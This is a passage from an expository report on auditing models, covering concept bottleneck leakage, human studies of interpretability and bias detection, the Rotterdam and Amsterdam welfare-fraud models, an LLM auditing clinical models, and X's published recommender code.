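On MPI3D, the task was to name an object's shape using concepts that contain little information about shape. All the models predicted these concepts perfectly. The ordinary model also named nearly every shape correctly, even though results from the strict model and two other methods that restrict what reaches the label predictor indicated that the concepts support only about 25% accuracy. An auditor could therefore have checked every concept value, found no mistakes and learned almost nothing about why the ordinary model chose one shape over another.

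No sensible developer would pick concepts so unrelated to the task, so this case is an extreme example of leakage rather than a typical one. With birds and animals, the measured leakage was small and the strict model lost only two to four percentage points. The penalty was also much less effective on real photographs. It left nearly all the leakage in place on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains difficult to remove completely for varied images.

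Some later designs, called concept embedding models, store each concept as a vector of several numbers. On MPI3D, these models held more information about the missing attribute (43.2%) than a network with no concept labels (35.0%). *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) finds strong evidence that they leak substantially whatever settings the developer chooses. A vector labeled with a concept's name may therefore be little easier to audit than an ordinary embedding.

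Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, also penalise excess information in the concept layer, but they seem to avoid the trade-off. They report that accuracy on birds rises, for instance from 70.8% to 72.7% for one jointly trained model, though results on animals were mixed. Unlike Almudévar and colleagues' penalty, theirs limits how much the concept layer reveals about the image while rewarding it for predicting the answer, so it can still reward extra information about the species, the kind that made 0.62 mean "grackle". Higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that this kind of leakage has gone, although they also report lower leakage.

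### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concept values leak but denies that developers should always try to prevent it. People can rarely list and label every concept that matters. For example, a model without "scales" on its list will struggle to recognise reptiles. If the list is incomplete, a perfectly strict model has to discard useful information, and Espinosa Zarlenga thinks few people will want a model that is much less accurate as a result.

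He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let *R* be the part of the model's representation that stays the same when a person corrects the concepts, and let *X* be the image:

- *Sufficiency*: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). Once the true concepts are known, *R* tells as much about the answer as the whole image does.
- *Localisation*: whatever a concept contributes to the answer sits in the part of the representation that a correction to this concept overwrites.

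To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds another loss, the task loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. The label predictor must then perform well using the true concepts and *R*. He expects networks to prefer the simplest solution, which is to read each concept from the place where corrections appear. In one test, he trained a network without a concept loss but overwrote chosen values with true concepts during training. Each of these values came to predict its own concept fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81.

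His main comparison uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The strict model used independent training. The leaky model had the same 22 named values plus 500 unnamed ones, and was trained with the additional loss. The leaky model identified 73.31% of the birds, and the strict model identified 47.61%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

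Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the additional loss, the overlap fell to 2.01. He argues that if the strict model counts as interpretable, the leaky one should too.

The overlap shows that the additional loss keeps the named concepts in use, which is valuable. But the accuracy figures suggest that these concepts are not the whole reason for an answer. For at least a quarter of the birds, the leaky model was right and the strict model was wrong. The concept values were equally accurate and the top weights were nearly the same, so the difference must come largely from the unnamed values. Counting the top five weights cannot detect this, because many small weights can add up. If all values lie between 0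 and 1, five weights of 2 can change a score by at most 10, while 500 weights of 0.1 can change it by 50.

An auditor with access to the weights could measure the effect more directly by taking two photographs with the same concept values, swapping their unnamed values and checking whether the answers change. If the answers often change, the concept values only partly explain them.

Espinosa Zarlenga grants that a reader cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions either when the list of concepts is incomplete. This overlooks that a strict model's answer follows from the listed values, so even a short list explains the answer almost completely, though it describes the bird poorly. That matters to an auditor because someone who contests a decision needs an explanation of the answer. Still, a model that names the wrong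 species more than half the time is not much use to them, so the strict model is not automatically the better choice.

Unnamed values could also carry information that the system should not use, such as a proxy for ethnicity. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this a legitimate worry but rightly says it applies to neural networks in general. But the point of collecting concept labels was to make the model easier to audit than other neural networks, and using 500 unnamed values loses part of this advantage.

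### When a true correction makes the answer worse

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that his two conditions do not rule out harmful interventions, which they define as those that increase the average task loss. They proved that the increase can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Their proof uses a specially constructed case, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

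A simplified knee model shows how this can happen. Suppose the predicted grade is the value for "bone spur" plus one unnamed value. In blurred X-rays, the detector misses bone spurs and reports 0, so the network has learned to set the unnamed value to 1 for those images, which gives the correct grade of 1. If a radiologist corrects "bone spur" from 0 to 1, the predicted grade rises to 2, because the unnamed value is still compensating for the detector's mistake.

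Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss trains the model for the case where users have corrected every concept, but users facing dozens of concepts will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues tested partial correction on the bird photographs with 80 lists of 50 concepts, simulating true corrections in 512 random orders. With the additional loss, correcting every concept helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss was at some point higher than before any corrections.

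They then added a penalty that applies whenever one more correction makes the loss worse:

penalty = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The percentages overstate the problem because they count any increase, however small. With the additional loss alone, the largest average increase along an order was typically about 0.005. In a model with neither remedy, correcting everything produced an average increase of about 0.02. The new penalty reduced that largest increase from 0.005 to 0.0004. Harm was more common when the list left more of the task unexplained, which is also when developers have most reason to allow leakage.

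These results suggest that changing a concept value and watching the answer is a less reliable way for an auditor to test how the model uses that concept. If unnamed values depend on the concept but stay fixed during the test, the model receives a combination of values that may never have appeared in training, and its response can be misleading.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to keep the combination realistic by updating the unnamed values after each correction. Their model learns how the named and unnamed values vary together. With one of each, the rule reduces to

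new unnamed value = old unnamed value + (covariance ÷ variance of the concept value) × (corrected concept − predicted concept)

If the ratio in the knee example is −1, correcting "bone spur" from 0 to 1 lowers the unnamed value from 1 to 0, and the total stays at the right grade. Marcou and colleagues report that their model is more accurate than competing models on incomplete lists, and that corrections still work. The unnamed values are still unreadable, so the model is easier to correct but its reasons are no more complete.

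### Longer lists

The strict bird model did badly largely because it used only 22 concepts, which Espinosa Zarlenga chose at random. A developer would try to choose the most useful ones. Koh and colleagues' independently trained model identified 76% of the birds using all 112 attributes, although it used a different network. Adding concepts can therefore recover much of the accuracy that would otherwise have to come from leakage.

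Longer lists cost more because people have to label every concept for every training example. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) note in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that expert labels are expensive and seldom available. The bird data also make completeness look easier to achieve than it is. Each species has its own profile of attributes, so the full list identifies the bird, but no list of attributes determines whether a borrower will repay.

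Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from the same bird photographs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the bird dataset. They list noisy, missing and subjective labels among its flaws, and say it is unclear whether the concept lists in existing datasets are complete. Leakage appears in several kinds of data and under several measures, which is strong evidence that it happens. But because researchers have mostly studied birds, the evidence about how much it matters in a lending or welfare decision is weak.

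Language models may make longer lists of concepts practical. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some recent systems are effectively concept bottleneck models, though they aren't called that. In these systems, a developer writes a fixed set of questions, a language model answers them for each input, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action. If the developer writes the rule by hand and it accepts only yes or no, training can't make the rule treat 0.62 as meaning "grackle", and an auditor can recompute every decision from the answers.

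The answers can still depend on information that is irrelevant to the question. A language model's answer to "Has the applicant documented their income?" might change with the applicant's name, much as the bird model could give a value for bill length when no bill was visible. An auditor can test for this by asking the question twice and changing only the name.

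## Do readable inputs help auditors find faults?

Readable inputs make faults easier to find only if the people reading them notice what is wrong, and researchers rarely test whether they do. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) included an evaluation with people, though its keyword search may have missed some. The existing experiments and two investigations of Dutch welfare systems suggest that readable inputs mainly help auditors decide what to test.

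### Apartment prices and the extra bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The first, with 1,250 people, randomly varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether participants could see its formula. This made four groups, and a fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same predictions for all but one of the apartments in the test.

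The two-feature formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula therefore added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone. The researchers put an apartment like this at the end of the test to see who would notice that the prediction was far too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction than people who couldn't.

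A second experiment, with 750 people and typical American prices, gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at catching mistakes. In the fourth, a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms also removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment. The harm seems to depend on how the designer presents the model, but seeing the formula did not help people catch the mistake in any of the four experiments.

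These experiments tested visible formulas. Every participant had readable inputs and none worked with an embedding, so the results don't show that named features are useless.

More recent experiments had mostly similar results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from a system that combines several types of data. Showing people separate information for each type made them follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see inside the model made errors about 6% smaller on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

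*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports the clearest contrary result. People marked brief arousals in sleep recordings, and their work was scored on both missed and false detections. Transparent assistance beat black-box assistance by 18% on average, and by about 30% when people used it for quality control. Participants also found the transparent version easier to validate, which may explain the difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests that its own displays failed because they gave people no way to tell whether the advice was correct.

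### How many features people can follow

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of supposedly readable models by hand, and to say how an output would change if an input changed. People were less accurate when the calculation took more operations.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for a limit on the number of concepts in an explanation. They showed 125 people photographs of places and asked which concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", each photograph contained. A formula then turned the answers into scores for four types of scene. The researchers chose photographs for which perfect answers would give the highest score to the scene the model had predicted.

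| What people saw | Concepts in the photograph that they recognised | Model's prediction scored highest | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |

People who saw ten example photographs for each scene but no concepts guessed the model's prediction 60.0% of the time and took only 11.6 seconds. The concepts therefore helped little and required a good deal of extra work.

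Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than about 32 concepts, but this limit rests mainly on preference. Offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts, and nobody tested it beyond 32. The limit also applies less directly to a loan file, which states the applicant's income, whereas participants had to find the concepts in photographs. Still, the full bird model has 112 attributes and Rotterdam's fraud model has 315 inputs, and probably nobody could keep either list in mind.

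### Noticing discrimination

An auditor looking for discrimination has to recognise which features matter, and this is harder when the features are proxies for a protected trait. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge loan applicants with help from a logistic regression that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. In both versions the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

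People were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed university. In both cases the charts led people to approve fewer women, perhaps because a biased prediction is easier to accept when it comes with a reason.

The researchers then told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths test for selection rates, and told some of them which colleges mostly women attended. Among participants who had the charts, these disclosures made the proxy bias easier to recognise and led to fairer decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), explanations of an AI system's bias also made parole decisions fairer. In both studies, people did better when they had information about fairness as well as an account of the model's inputs.

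A list of features can even reassure people about a highly discriminatory model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 people its predictions for eight candidates, along with each candidate's race, gender, grades and other details. One group also saw accuracy figures, and another saw those figures plus charts and similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

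People with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. The group with the least information noticed problems with race or gender most often, with 12 of its 28 people mentioning them. Nobody worked out the whole rule. The groups were small, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the available features are the ones that affect the outcome. A single paired query that changed a Black man's recorded race would have shown that race could decide the outcome.

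People can misread outcome tests too. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard of four fairness measures for a job-recommendation system. Forty-two of the 70 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute they had chosen. But the median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was 43%, and people who scored higher were no better at finding the group.

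### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

The journalists who investigated Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model had much more material to examine than these participants. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they sent public records requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam's first response included the code that trained the model, a list of the inputs with their relative importance, performance reports and a handbook for data scientists. Over the following year, the city added the trained model itself and descriptions of the inputs.

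The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web file with charts of each input. The file's source code turned out to contain the real records, without names or postcodes. The whole process took nearly two years.

The city investigated people whose scores were in the top 10%, so the team treated that share as "high risk". It ran two kinds of test for every input. The first compared groups in the unaltered training data. The second applied a paired query to everyone in the data, for example by scoring one copy in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman.

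The second kind of test often gave a different result. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate, but when the team changed only parenthood, the figure for parents with one child fell to 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other inputs that go with being a parent. But women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real data and almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, so other inputs had been offsetting part of the effect of gender.

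Language had a larger effect. About 20 inputs concerned it, and when the team set every measure of Dutch proficiency to "poor" for everyone, people were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk as when every measure was set to "strong". Age had the largest effect. It could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

Braun and colleagues also report that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be high-risk as a single Dutch man. They built the two profiles from traits they already knew would raise or lower the score, so the figure shows how far the effects of those traits can add up, but is weaker evidence of the typical gap between mothers and single men.

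Some faults were in the data. People under 27 should have made up about 880 of the training records but accounted for only 52, so the model was trained on very little data about the age group it scored most harshly. Many recipients had the language code "0", which city officials could not explain. The system's code also contained a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often. Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it, but said that similar internal checks later found bias and led it to suspend the model.

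The team never learned which people in the data had committed fraud, so it could not compare error rates between groups. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called this "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh, but the improvement is small given how intrusive the investigations are.

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that people could have identified the biases before the city used the model by examining its categories alongside the history of Dutch welfare. They are partly right. The Dutch Court of Audit examined the inputs and named fluency in Dutch as one that could lead to discrimination. Anyone reading the list of inputs could also object to the use of caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

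But the list of inputs doesn't show the direction or size of their effects. The language inputs did not count against every minority, since Turkish speakers were under-represented in the high-risk group. Being single made little difference, while the length of a person's current or last relationship made more. Readable names also did not make the model easy to repair. Rotterdam changed its selection of inputs four times before it gave up in 2021.

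### Amsterdam's 15 inputs

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, its additive model for screening welfare applications. None of the model's 15 features stated gender, nationality or ethnic background. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city supplied its code and documents as soon as the reporters asked. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and returned totals for each group.

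The designers knew that some of the 15 features might be proxies. To find out, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The figures for the original model, by nationality, were:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
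| Share wrongly flagged among those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows the opposite. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality fared even worse, and were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged. The caseworkers whom the model would replace had different biases. They seemed less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants.

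The city then retrained the model after reweighting past cases. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those of Western applicants and less to those of non-Western applicants, and it did the opposite for the other cases. This removed most of the gap between these two groups in the earlier test data, but the gap between parents and non-parents grew.

In 2023 the city piloted the new model on live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the City of Amsterdam announced it for April to July in the Dutch algorithm register. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had aimed for fewer, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than before. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve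 the system.

More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients, so the threshold was probably too low, which would explain the excess of investigations. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

The readable design helped surprisingly little here, possibly because the curves were hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the models Amsterdam chose, explainable boosting machines, often learn curves too irregular for anyone to check against what they know about the subject. But smoother curves would not have solved the main problem, because nationality was not an input and so had no curve. The city could measure the bias only by comparing results for people whose nationality it knew. Guo and Geiger (2025) ask in *Inside Amsterdam's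 high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* whether programs of this kind can ever be fair. The table above suggests that the answer depends partly on the measure of fairness, and a list of features cannot settle which measure to use.

### What exposed each fault

| Fault | List of inputs | Outcome test | Code or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam: Dutch skills stand in for ethnicity | Enough to raise the suspicion | Needed to measure the effect | Model needed to run the test |
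| Rotterdam: caseworkers' opinions affect the score | Enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| Rotterdam: parents flagged too often, mostly because of related inputs | Showed only that parenthood was an input | Needed | Model and data needed to separate the causes |
| Rotterdam: very few young people in the training data | No sign | No sign | Data needed |
| Rotterdam: nobody used the script for checking bias | No sign | No sign | Code needed, plus the city's confirmation |
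| Amsterdam: non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | At most a suspicion of proxies | Needed, with nationality and rechecked cases | Not needed |
| Amsterdam: bias reversed in the pilot | No sign | Needed, on live applications | Not needed |
| Amsterdam: too many investigations | No sign | Needed, on live applications | Training records suggested the cause |

The field evidence fits the experiments fairly well. Auditors who read Rotterdam's inputs noticed the language features, as participants in Goyal and colleagues' study noticed gender. Amsterdam's proxies were as hard to judge from a list as the women's colleges were. In these two cases, simplicity mattered less than access. Journalists could measure the biases of Rotterdam's 500-tree model once they had access to it, but the people who built Amsterdam's model did not see its bias from its additive formula.

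The named inputs were still useful in the tests. Braun and colleagues could change every record in Rotterdam's data to describe a woman, or someone who spoke poor Dutch, because the model had inputs for gender and language skill. If the records had been embeddings, they could have compared the scores of men and women, but would have struggled to change gender without changing anything else.

### Would trained auditors do better?

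Defenders of readable models can fairly object that most of the laboratory participants were members of the public recruited online, not auditors. The apartment study supports this objection. To design their test, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the formula, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and invented an apartment to exploit the fault. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Their participants had to judge one apartment at a time, whereas an auditor can look for faults in the model as a whole, as the doctors who found the asthma pattern did.

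Professional training is not a reliable protection, however. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes research in which data scientists misunderstood Shapley values but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready to use. In Verheyden and colleagues' study, the human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. None of these people were professional auditors either, but organisations often ask people like them to check a model.

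*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports the most direct test of a skilled auditor, in this case the language model GPT-6 Astra. Liu and Yang trained models on 25 named facts about stroke patients and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. In some copies, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk. In others, the model underestimated the risk for one group of patients, or the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary value of a measurement such as blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times by submitting invented patients and reading the predictions, without being told that there was a flaw.

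The auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It audited each model three times and always reached the same result, so it missed only one of the 24 flaws. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. A short program that the researchers wrote to look for the three types of flaw found all 24. So a capable auditor didn't need a simple formula or access to the weights. The input names were essential for one type of flaw, because an auditor can't tell that a risk factor shifts the prediction in the wrong direction without knowing what the factor is.

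The language model also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check the researchers had set in advance. Most of these were real but small jumps in risk, while 15% of the 1,089 did not exist in the model at all. The planted flaws were large, typically multiplying or dividing the odds by about 2.7. They all concerned named inputs, so the experiment can't show how well the same auditor would do with an embedding.

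## What outsiders can learn from a recommender's code: the case of X

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed several times since 2023. Over the same period, it replaced most of the feed's hand-made features with a learned model. This makes X a useful but imperfect before-and-after case, because X changed how much it published from one release to the next and even the 2023 version relied on a neural network to rank posts.

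### From a fourfold boost to a model input

Twitter released the first version of its recommender's code on 31 March 2023. The documentation for X's older repository lists several components with fairly clear jobs. TweepCred rates a user's reputation from the network of who follows whom, SimClusters groups accounts into communities, and real-graph predicts how likely one user is to interact with another. But the code did not specify how to rank posts. As the Knight First Amendment Institute explained, models learned this from users' past behaviour, and Twitter did not release those models.

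The hand-written rules around the models were much easier to read. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, describe how the code favoured authors with a blue checkmark, which users could buy. By default it multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. If the models gave a verified author's post 0.3 and an unverified author's post 1.0, the verified post would rise to 1.2 and come first for viewers who followed both authors, but rise only to 0.6 and come second for those who followed neither.

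Other names raised suspicions that outsiders could not settle by reading the code. Fortune (2023) reported that readers quickly found labels such as "author_is_elon", "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_republican". Comments in the code described the labels as only for metrics, to check that changes to the feed did not harm one group more than others. Elon Musk, who owned the company, said he had not known about them. Outsiders could not tell from the label names whether Twitter only counted these authors' posts or also promoted them.

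Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release highly redacted but found some weights in the documentation of a companion repository. Under those weights, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

The next big update, in September 2025, added 65,319 lines of code. The explicit boosts for verified authors were gone or remained only in code that no longer ran. Instead, the system passed an author's verification status to the ranking model as one of its inputs. Outsiders could read the multiplier of 4 in the 2023 code, but from the updated code they could tell only that the model received the verification status, not whether that status raised a post's score, lowered it or made no difference.

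The update also added 13 labels and other annotations that Grok, X's language model, assigns to each post. They record, for example, whether Grok classifies a post as spam, violent or low quality, and how much it resembles "slop". The release doesn't define these terms. The code receives Grok's annotations and removes a flagged post if X has switched on the relevant filter.

### Tracing a post back from the feed

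Bekavac and Mayer wanted to know how much an outsider could learn from the 2025 code. Almost nobody had tried this kind of audit. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study, of news apps, had inspected source code directly.

Because the repository has about 615,000 lines, the researchers used X's public statements to choose which components to examine, such as Grok and the checkmarks. They then started from the code that assembles the finished feed and worked backwards to the data and models behind each component, ignoring code that the published feed never calls. They followed each signal until they found its source or reached something X had not published, which they call a dead end.

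They sorted the components into four classes:

- *Fully inspectable*: the repository contains both the logic and its numbers. TweepCred, for example, converts a measure of a user's position in the follower network, called PageRank, into a score from 0 to 100 using the formula 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank). A tenfold increase in PageRank therefore adds about 12 points.
- *Parameter-dependent*: the logic is there, but X sets the values elsewhere. By default, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and X can override this.
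- *Interface only*: the code calls a model or service that X has not published, as it does for Grok's labels.
- *Opaque*: only a name appears. One example is an internal table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra routes into people's feeds.

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes by tracing how the code handles a verified user's reply for a viewer who doesn't follow that user. The reply must be less than 48 hours old, a rule anyone can read. An unpublished model called Navi then predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like or answer the reply. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. This leaves 0.5625 of the score, unless X has changed the defaults.

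The repository gives all 30 ranking weights as 0.0. These cannot be the values X uses, because every post would then score zero. The repository also gives limits for each weight, which are slightly more informative. For example, the weight for a predicted report to moderators can range from −20,000 to 0, so an outsider can tell that X doesn't reward posts for attracting reports, but not how heavily it penalises them.

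Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in code that the published feed uses, and 36 references to missing parameters in 2023 code that the 2025 feed no longer reaches. One of those missing parameters controlled a privilege for verified authors, and others controlled filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who searched for suspicious names could easily have reported these as live rules, and Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have made this mistake if they hadn't checked which code the feed calls. Readable names are therefore a poor guide unless the auditor also knows which code runs.

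The code also contains a successor to the 2023 party labels. Grok can mark a post as left, right or neutral, and a comment again describes the label as only for metrics. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. But if X turns on a logging setting, the system records how many posts of each kind it showed each identifiable viewer. Outsiders can't see what happens to those records.

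The audit covers only the repository as it stood in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the rewritten code that X published in January 2026, partly because they had already started and partly because X's help pages still referred to the older repository. They also could not confirm which of the parts they examined were running on X.

### What blocked the audit

Some of the 13 gaps exist because X withheld a setting or a service, which would obstruct an audit of named features just as much. Others exist because a learned model makes the judgment. Bekavac and Mayer list what is missing in each case but do not divide the gaps this way. Their list supports roughly the following count:

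| Cause | Gaps | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld settings, data or services | Settings and data for TweepCred; codes for Grok's topic categories; table of evergreen posts; index of evergreen videos; source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks; the product that supplies the video carousel; 30 ranking weights; on/off switches | 8 |
| Judgments inside a learned model | Navi; Phoenix, an alternative ranking model; the process that produces Grok's labels | 3 |
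| Some of each | Interest-similarity scores from SimClusters; definitions of Grok's labels | 2 |

The eight gaps in the first row resemble Northpointe's refusal to publish the COMPAS weights, in that X could close them by publishing a table, a number or some ordinary code. Publication would only partly resolve the two mixed cases. X could release the service that supplies the SimClusters scores, but the scores rest on about 145,000 communities, which the code does not define. If X listed every label Grok may assign, outsiders would still not know how Grok classifies a post as slop.

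A simple count understates the importance of the learned models, because Navi scores every post that reaches the ranking stage. Secrecy also contributes to these three gaps. If auditors could run Navi, they could score the same post with and without a checkmark and measure the difference, without understanding how the model works. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that researchers request this comparison.

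Grok may also label the same post differently the second time, so even an auditor with its prompts and weights might not be able to reproduce the label that led to a decision. But X stores each label, so an auditor with access to them could at least see which one the system used.

### The release without hand-made features

In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten recommender. In its documentation, X (2026) claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The main component is a new version of Phoenix, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that X adapted from Grok. It uses a user's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict what they will do with each candidate post. To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, the system turns users and posts into embeddings and compares them using dot products,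 as the film recommender does.

Many hand-written rules remain around the model:

- Before scoring, filters remove duplicates, old posts, the viewer's own posts, posts the viewer has already seen, paywalled posts the viewer can't open, and anything from blocked or muted accounts or with muted keywords.
- After scoring, the system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts those of posts from strangers.
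- A final check removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore.

The system also still attaches the author's verification status to each post, though this doesn't establish that Phoenix uses it.

In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code "redacted" and objected that it gives people a false sense that they could use it for oversight. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, considered it less transparent than it might seem, because earlier versions had directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts. His reason overstates what the "author_is_elon" label could show, but the verified-author boosts support his broader point. An outsider can find a preference by reading the code if it is a number in a rule, but would need experiments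 to find the same preference in Phoenix.

X later published much more. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes a release on 13 August that included the working weights for the formula

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and sharing a copied link 20. Pressing "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not a count of how many people have taken it. Readers soon wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them. X says a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If the chance of a like is 2%, it adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the score. A report that is a thousand times less likely subtracts 234 × 0.00002, or about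 0.0047, less than half as much.

The new system is therefore more readable than the phrase about eliminating features suggests. It resembles a concept bottleneck model, since a network that nobody can read produces a short list of named values and a simple formula combines them. The names are unusually easy to test. An auditor with X's logs could take all the posts to which Phoenix gave a 2% chance of a like and check whether viewers liked about 2% of them. Anyone can now also object to what X rewards, such as counting a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like, even if the reply is angry.

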